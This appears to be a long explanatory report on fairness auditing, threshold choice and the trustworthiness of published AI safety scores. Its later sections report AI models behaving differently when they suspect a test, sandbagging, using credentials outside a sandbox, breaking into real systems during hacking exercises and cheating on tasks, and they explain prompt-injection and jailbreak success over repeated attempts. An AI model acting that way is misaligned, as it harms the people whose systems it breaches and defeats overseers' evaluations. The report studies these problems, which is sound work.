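The more groups a developer tests, the more likely one is to show a gap by chance. A simulation in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) divides 1,000 people into 26 groups of about 38. If the model works equally well for every group and an auditor tests each one separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 74% (1 − 0.95²⁶).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each group of patients with everyone else. With 26 groups, a gap would count only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference) was below about 0.0019. This prevents most false alarms but also causes some real gaps to be missed. If a model were 90% accurate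 for a group of 40 people, the margin of error would grow from 9 percentage points to about 15.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) adopts, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/26 of 5%, the second with 2/26 of 5%, and so on. The auditor then flags the group with the last p-value that is within its limit, along with every group before it. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 and the rest were large, this procedure would flag three groups and Bonferroni would flag one. The paper's guarantee assumes that the groups do not overlap, so it would not cover an audit that tested both women and older women.

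These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. A critic who looks at 40 groups and publishes the worst result will often find a gap that is due to chance. A developer could also dismiss a real gap by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons. Readers therefore need to know how many groups the auditor tested and whether the auditor chose them in advance.

### Estimating results for small groups

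Statisticians can better estimate a model's performance for a small group by also using data from related groups. For Hispanic women over 80, Herlihy and colleagues also use the model's results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. Their estimate departs from the overall pattern when the group's own data provide enough evidence for a difference. In tests on the diabetes records, their method was much more accurate for groups of 25 or fewer than the usual approach of calculating each group's performance separately, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower. An earlier method, *Model-based metrics* (2021), produced even narrower intervals in the same tests, but they missed the true value too often.

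Organisations that use the same model could also share their results. *SureMap* (2024) proposes this for customers who buy, say, the same speech recognition system and test it on their own users.

Borrowing data from other groups does not always produce a useful estimate for a small group. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) reports useful estimates for a group of Black patients with only 11 false negatives, but the confidence interval for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was too wide to be useful. The estimate may also miss a fault that affects only the small group. If the group has six people, for example, its estimate depends mostly on data from everyone else. A developer who uses such a method should also publish the group's raw counts.

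### Why an unexplained gap still deserves investigation

Defenders of group results can accept all these objections and still want developers to publish the gaps. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that measures like PPV concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. She considers a difference in this ratio an important reason to suspect unfairness, though it does not in itself make an algorithm unfair.

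For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.5 to 1 for Black defendants and 0.8 to 1 for white defendants. Unequal base rates alone cannot explain this difference. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the ratio was about 1.6 to 1 in both groups because their PPV and sensitivity were equal. The difference could still arise without a fault in the model, because a well-calibrated model with a single threshold tends to catch a larger share of cases in the higher-risk group, as the ideal model did in the blood test example.

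Hellman also notes that making algorithms more accurate would reduce the unfairness. Similarly, the formula for false positive rates shows that if sensitivity and PPV both rose to 90% in that example, the rates would fall from 47% and 20% to 10% and about 4%. The gap would shrink from 27 points to 6 with no change in the base rates.

A gap can harm people even when its cause is innocent. For example, speech recognition might work worse for one group because its members' recordings are noisier. Herlihy and colleagues point out that those speakers would be harmed just as much, but the developer would know to work on handling noise. Some gaps are also avoidable, as the companies in *Gender Shades* showed by reducing theirs.

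Outsiders can investigate a gap only if they have enough data. Because ProPublica had released its data on individual defendants, Chouldechova could adjust for age and criminal record, and another researcher could find the error in the reoffending rate. The false positive rates alone would not have been enough for either.

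## Who should choose the threshold

ProPublica counted a medium COMPAS score as a flag, and some critics thought that threshold was too low. A higher threshold would have changed every error rate in the dispute. In any system that produces a score, lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. The developer, the user and the person being scored may each prefer a different balance between the two.

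In the surveillance example from Mitchell and colleagues, the operator worries most about missed targets, while the people under surveillance worry most about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to explain which errors they had prioritised, and added that a digital model card should ideally have a slider. A reader could drag the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and watch the false positives fall and the false negatives rise.

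"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives results for its own smile detector only at a threshold of 0.5. Its only comment on that choice is that all four error rates are similar there. That is good enough for a photo app, but it would be an odd reason to choose a threshold in a hospital.

### Working out a threshold from the harms

A slider shows what each threshold would do, but readers still have to pick one. Van Calster and colleagues think the choice should follow from the harm each error does. If a surgeon would accept up to *k* unnecessary operations for each cancer treated correctly, then:

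threshold = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

The thresholds of 5% to 40% that clinicians gave for ADNEX therefore imply very different views of unnecessary surgery.

| Threshold | Unnecessary advanced operations accepted per cancer treated correctly |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 40% | 1.5 |

Clinicians at both ends of this range could be right, because patients differ. For example, a woman who hopes to have children may be more anxious than most patients to avoid an unnecessary advanced operation.

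Van Calster and colleagues object to letting a statistical formula choose the threshold. One popular formula picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine, and it implies that the best threshold equals the share of patients who have the condition. For the 894 women in the ADNEX test, that would be 49%, higher than any threshold in the clinicians' range. Setting a target such as "at least 90% sensitivity" instead ignores how many false alarms a hospital would have to accept to reach it.

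Choosing a threshold by weighing the harm of a false match against the harm of a missed one requires a score that is a well-calibrated probability and a person who takes both harms seriously. Police use of face recognition often meets neither requirement. The scores measure how similar two faces look, on a scale that differs between products, and an extra lead benefits the officer while someone else bears the risk of a mistaken arrest.

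### Amazon's Rekognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 testing Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of Congress, leaving the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with someone who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

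Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Roughly 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the white members were falsely matched, though the first figure represents only about 11 people.

Amazon replied that the ACLU should have used a higher threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson saying the company guided police to use at least 95%. The same day, Amazon executive Wood (2018) gave the figure as 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. *About-Face*, a timeline from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), records other settings that Amazon had shown or helped to design.

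| Where the threshold appeared | Setting |
|---|---|
| Amazon's default, and an example on its website of verifying users | 80% |
| Amazon blog post with a police client, before the ACLU's test | 85% |
| Spokesperson's advice for police | At least 95% |
| Wood's advice for police | At least 99% |
| System Amazon helped design for police in Washington County, Oregon | No minimum; officers saw the five best matches |

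Amazon was right that the threshold mattered. According to The CCTV User Group, the company repeated the test with 850,000 faces at a 99% threshold and got no false matches. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, compared 1,959 American and British politicians with arrest photos. Twelve were wrongly matched at a 90% threshold, and none at 95%.

But these results cover only false matches. A system that never matched anybody would also have no false matches, so police also need to know how many true matches they would miss at a 99% threshold. The Oregon police evidently worried about this, since an Amazon spokesman defended them as "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads".

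The ACLU's best argument was about the default threshold. When a developer lets customers choose the threshold, it still chooses for those who never change the default. Amazon marketed Rekognition to police, did not ask customers what they would use it for, and gave them all a default that it considered unsuitable for police work.

Amazon has since barred police from using Rekognition to match faces in criminal investigations. Its cloud division, AWS, publishes a document much like a model card, *Rekognition face matching*, which suggests thresholds such as 95 for checking identities and 80 for finding people in photos and videos. AWS advises customers to collect pairs of their own images, label each pair as a match or not, and try different thresholds until they are satisfied.

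AWS gives results at one threshold, 95, from an outside laboratory that tested six groups defined by skin tone and gender. In the worst group, Rekognition correctly rejected 99.99988% of pairs showing different people, which leaves about 1.2 false matches per million pairs. That rate is excellent for checking a traveller against one passport photo, but a search compares one face with many. At the same rate, a search of 25,000 photos would produce a false match about 3% of the time, and a search of 19 million would produce about 23 false matches. Customers therefore can't judge a threshold without knowing how many photos they will search.

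Wood compared the threshold to the temperature of a pizza oven. In a passage quoted in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, he called it "a very reasonable idea" for the government to tell police what threshold to use.

### Police face searches in the UK

British police set the threshold for their own searches. Officers compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photos. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). One chief constable sets the threshold for every force, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, as the minister Sarah Jones (2026) explained in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament.

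In December 2025 the government published an official test of the Cognitec software, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. Some searches were for people whose photo was in the database, and others for people whose photo was not. In the table, a false match means the software returned somebody when the person searched for wasn't in the database.

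| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

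At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five, but the gap between their false match rates grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. A critic who wanted the most striking ratio would quote the result at 0.80, although a threshold of 0.70 would harm far more people in both groups.

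Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different gap between groups. The software then found 83% of the Black men in the database and 99% of the Asian men.

A false match puts the person whose custody photo comes up at risk, so the National Physical Laboratory also estimated who those people would be if police searched for the same mix of people they arrest. Black women make up about 1% of arrests in the figures it used, but they would be 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70 and 4% with no threshold. They would still be better off with the threshold, because only 13% of such searches would then return anyone.

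### How the police changed the setting and changed it back

In another written answer, Jones said that the Home Office received the first findings of bias in March 2024 and that ministers learned of them that October. The other details come from police documents that journalists obtained. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

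The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The documents described the loss as a significant blow to operations, but those figures don't show how many of the missing matches were correct. In the official test, moving from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the true matches, so most of the matches that disappeared may have been false. But blurred images from security cameras may get much lower scores than the good photos in the test, in which case the police did lose suspects. They could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of the investigations.

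The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said the software finds more than 99% of true matches at the police's setting. Based on the official test, that would mean a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten test searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned someone else. The real rate could be higher, because the police database has about 100 times as many photos as the test did.

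Police have a reasonable case for a low threshold. A trained operator and an investigator are supposed to review every match and look for other evidence before acting, so a false match may waste only a few minutes, while a missed one may leave a violent offender unidentified. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. But the case depends on the reviews, and in November 2026 police inspectors reported that some investigators had not known that a match needed further enquiries, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

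Secrecy also kept the choice from people whose job was to question it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Police have been more open about live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some forces use a threshold of 0.6. The software comes from a different company, and an earlier official test of it found no significant difference between groups at 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. At 0.58 and 0.56, it wrongly matched more Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Lowering the threshold slightly was therefore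 enough to make the system measurably unequal, and the public could check whether police were using a threshold at which this happened.

Better software can make the choice easier. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) ran the same test on a replacement made by Idemia. Every true match scored at least 3,981 and every false one at most 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. At a threshold low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. Real searches use worse pictures and a much larger database, so the scores of true and false matches will probably overlap and police will still have to choose a threshold.

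### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells patient record software to many American hospitals, along with a model that warns of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital sent an alert when the model's score reached 6 out of 100, which was within the range Epic recommended. The paper's figures imply the following counts.

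| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. A hospital could not have predicted either number from Epic's AUROC.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the threshold would have helped a hospital that wanted fewer alerts or fewer missed cases, but not one that wanted both. With an AUROC of 0.63, the model often ranked patients without sepsis above patients with it, and changing the threshold can't correct the ranking. The dispute over the threshold therefore mattered less than the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins.

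In 2022 Epic released a revised model with a new definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results don't apply to that version. In another Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), the original model had an AUROC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis lowered the AUROC to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. An alert is of little use once doctors already suspect sepsis, however well the hospital has chosen the threshold.

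### Refusals and repeated attempts in language models

People who use a language model usually can't change how cautious it is. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and may add a filter that scores each request and blocks those above a threshold.

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, or about five mistakes for each success. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a filter that prevents help with biological weapons but not for one that prevents rude jokes. The surgeon's reasoning applies here too, except that the developer chooses for everyone.

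Anthropic published both sides of this trade-off for one set of filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a model with 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had refused far too many harmless requests. OpenAI also reported both kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra. But results for a single setting don't show how many more attacks a stricter filter would have stopped, or how many more harmless requests it would have refused.

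The number of attempts matters as much as the setting. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, its chance of working at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. A developer who wants to reassure readers can therefore report 2% for the same attack that a critic reports as 87%.

Some system cards give several counts. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported how often attackers succeeded with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

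| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The last column, calculated from the first result, is much too high at 100 attempts. Attempts are not independent, probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others resist almost every attack. Readers therefore can't reliably work out the risk from repeated attempts using a single-attempt figure, so developers need to measure it.

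The most relevant count depends on the attacker. Someone typing requests into a chat window may lose their account after a few suspicious ones, but an attacker who plants instructions on thousands of web pages can try again every time a model visits one.

### What developers could publish

| What the developer provides | Who chooses the threshold | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Results at one threshold | The developer, in effect | Nobody can see what the alternatives would do |
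| Results at several thresholds | The user, from a short list | The best setting may fall between two of them |
| A slider or full curve | The user | The test data may not resemble the user's own |
| Tools for local testing | The user, with local evidence | The user needs labelled data and the skill to use it |

Results at one threshold are enough for a product whose threshold nobody can change, provided the developer explains the choice. For most other products, results at several thresholds are nearly as useful as a slider and easier to print. In the official British test, five thresholds were enough to show how each group's false match rate changed.

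Only local testing can show how a system performs on a police force's own camera images or a hospital's own patients. But false matches, like safety failures, are hard to measure when they are rare. If a customer tests 300 pairs of photos, each showing two different people, and sees no false matches, the true rate could still be 1%, which would return about 250 wrong people in a search of 25,000 photos. Most customers can't label enough pairs to rule that out, so they still need the developer's larger tests.

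None of these options obliges users to disclose the threshold they choose. British readers had a table of error rates for each group but still couldn't tell which row applied to them. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore have to publish it too, at least when the people it affects have no say. A doctor can discuss the harms with the patient who will bear them, but a chief constable gains from extra leads and suffers little from a false match, so someone else should be able to check the decision. The independent watchdog announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) could do this if it had the power to see the threshold and publish it.

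With language models, however, developers have to set the filter's threshold themselves, because a user who wanted help with a weapon would loosen it. Developers can still publish how many harmful requests get through, how many harmless ones the model refuses, and how both numbers would change at a stricter and a looser setting.

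## Whether published safety scores can be trusted

A developer's figure for how many harmful requests get past its filters is useful to readers only if the test resembled real use. Critics of safety scores doubt that many tests do. Campaigners for fuller reporting often share this doubt but think an imperfect score is better than none. The critics reply that a reassuring score can be harmful because it may lead people to rely on a model that nobody has shown to be safe.

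### Scores that rise with general ability

One reason to doubt published safety scores is that a model may do well on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis on the models' scores from 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as a single measure of each model's capability.

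They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. For *n* models with no ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

For example, if five models, listed from most to least capable, ranked second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety, four of them would have a *d* of 1. The correlation would be 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%.

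Ren and colleagues found a correlation almost that high for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions by what people tend to prefer. Some researchers had treated MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench and capability | 78.7% |
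| One capability benchmark and another, on average | 67.5% |
| Chatbot Arena and capability | 62.1% |
| Highest correlation that Ren and colleagues would call low | 40% |

A developer could therefore raise both scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They found it hard to guess in advance which safety benchmarks would have a low correlation with capability, so they recommend that the creators of safety benchmarks publish this correlation.

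These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier and ranged from very weak to very strong, and in such a mixed group, scores on almost any test of answer quality will rise with capability. The correlation is less useful for choosing between two leading models. A high correlation means that the developer could have got the score without doing any safety work. The score may still be accurate, since a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents.

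More recent critics worry that developers train models to pass the tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. In November 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would use login details or files from outside its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the testers had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also stated in its output, more often than other recent Claude models, that it might be in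 a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment test.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, even a large test can contain very little useful evidence. If it suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, only the other 40 might show how it behaves in real use. Even if it behaved well in all 40, its true failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. A reader who counted all 1,000 trials would put the limit at about 0.3%.

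A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour. It can mention the possibility of a test without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from better training, better recognition of tests or both, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

Testers usually learn whether a model suspects it is being tested from the reasoning it writes out before it acts. That reasoning is less reliable if the developer graded it during training, because the model may learn to write whatever earns a good grade. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published that August, lists this among the problems the company disclosed.

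The concern is older than Mythos 5.2. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, examined Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In March 2026, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether the model's awareness of tests had weakened the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

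### Low scores from weak testing

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean only that the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do. The score is a minimum, because even repeated failures don't prove that a model can't do something. Attackers who put in more effort than the testers may get more out of it. On the virology test described earlier, the question format alone hid an improvement of nine points.

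A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic begins its August argument about misalignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

Low scores are becoming rare in any case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review written for security specialists, says that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated: models now score close to the maximum. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Once a model passes a test, the developer can no longer use the result to show that the model lacks the ability, and has to rely on harder tests or on judgement.

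### Alarming scores from artificial tests

Others complain that safety tests make models look more dangerous than they are. Much of this argument was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to one widely repeated figure, the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for the earlier Opus 4.6.

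Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a program that imitated Firefox 147 but lacked some of the browser's critical defences. Nearly all successful attacks exploited the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

Critics called the 72% figure selective and misleading. It is misleading if taken to mean that Mythos Preview could break into most people's browsers, since a real attack would also have to get past the defences missing from the test. But 4.4% isn't the "true" figure either, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and will choose the easiest, and people who delay updates keep flaws that others have fixed. Readers also can't compare the 4.4% with Opus 4.6's 1%, because Opus 4.6's test still included the two flaws.

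The critics also cited an outside analysis in which much smaller open models found many of the same flaws. That analysis concerned finding flaws, whereas the Firefox figures measure the ability to exploit them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, assessed the two skills separately and partly supported both sides. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

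A test can also overstate ability if models have already seen the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises this objection to METR's well-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete. In the underlying collection, 64 tasks (about 34%) have public solutions. METR used 97 tasks, but it is unclear how many of those have public solutions, so the affected share could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. METR has since reported results on newer and harder tasks, and the objection may not apply to them.

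However, a test run under artificial conditions can still do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Such incidents show that a model can break into a real system, but if it thought it was in an exercise, they do not show that it would knowingly attack a stranger.

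A later incident is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

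The institute then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The artificial setting therefore doesn't seem to explain the attacks. A questionnaire about the model's values would also have made it look better than it behaved. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so their lower rate is hard to interpret.

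### What METR found at Anthropic

Readers who can't judge a score for themselves might trust an outside reviewer who has seen more of the evidence. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, starting with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) agreed but thought some of the supporting conclusions might be overconfident.

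In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but it criticized some of Anthropic's evidence. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

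Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models still had limited abilities and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

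How long a good safety score remains reassuring depends on why the model is safe. A more capable successor trained in the same way might also be safe if the current model is well aligned, but it may not be if the current model is safe because it can't do much damage.

METR worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake.

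In November METR published two further documents, this time after Anthropic gave it extensive access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

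Readers at least know about these gaps, because METR kept the right to disclose them and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Redaction was less extensive in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies' redactions hid nothing important to the report's conclusions except where METR said so.

Outside checking also seems to make developers search more thoroughly for problems. Anthropic had found the first three of its four hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. While gathering material to share with METR, it discovered a set of records that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

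### Whether the reviewer is independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

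Anthropic has since changed the terms. It could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under an arrangement announced that month, six METR staff get nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. This addresses the veto but not Gyges's other objections. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and reviewers who share an office with its staff may become closer to them.

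METR's willingness to call a client's evidence inadequate counts in its favour. However, it has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether it was right to agree.

Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, proposes that evaluators solve this by publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and could more easily spot an evaluator that was too friendly. Rival developers could also copy methods that work. She thinks the field needs this more than it needs auditors to verify companies' current claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. Anthropic's November redactions show how much her plan depends on the companies' consent.

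### One test for every company's models

An outside group that runs its own tests needs less cooperation from AI developers. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
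| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Because every model was tested on the same scenarios, readers can compare companies, which they can rarely do using the companies' own reports. The gaps at the extremes are too large to be explained by small differences in test conditions. Google has a model near each end of the table, so knowing which company made a model is a poor way to predict how it behaves.

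The smaller gaps are harder to interpret. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have the same 4% overall rate as a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario would need results for each scenario to tell the two models apart.

The earlier doubts also apply to the tracker. The three models with the lowest rates in the table were the top three in a general ranking by Artificial Analysis in November, so some of their advantage may come from general ability. An agent may have appeared honest because it detected that it was being tested. If developers begin to compete on the tracker, they will also have a reason to train their models on similar scenarios.

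### Audit cards

Readers need to know the conditions under which a test was run, whoever ran it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a short form for reporting them, modelled on the model card. Evaluators would justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They would also report six kinds of context, which could go in a separate card or an existing system card.

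Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of this information they already contained. For each feature, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Feature | What the evaluator would disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What they tested, why, and when the results will be out of date | 1.25 |
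| Method | How they ran the test and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Their access to the model, whether safeguards were on, and their time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How they got the job and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can ask for corrections | 1.10 |

No report contained comprehensive information about access or integrity, and 17 of the 20 contained none about integrity. Outside evaluators' seven reports averaged about 1.0 across all the features and principles, only slightly better than the 0.8 average for developers' 13. The scores measure disclosure and not quality, so an evaluator who disclosed that nobody had reviewed a report, and explained why, could get full marks for review.

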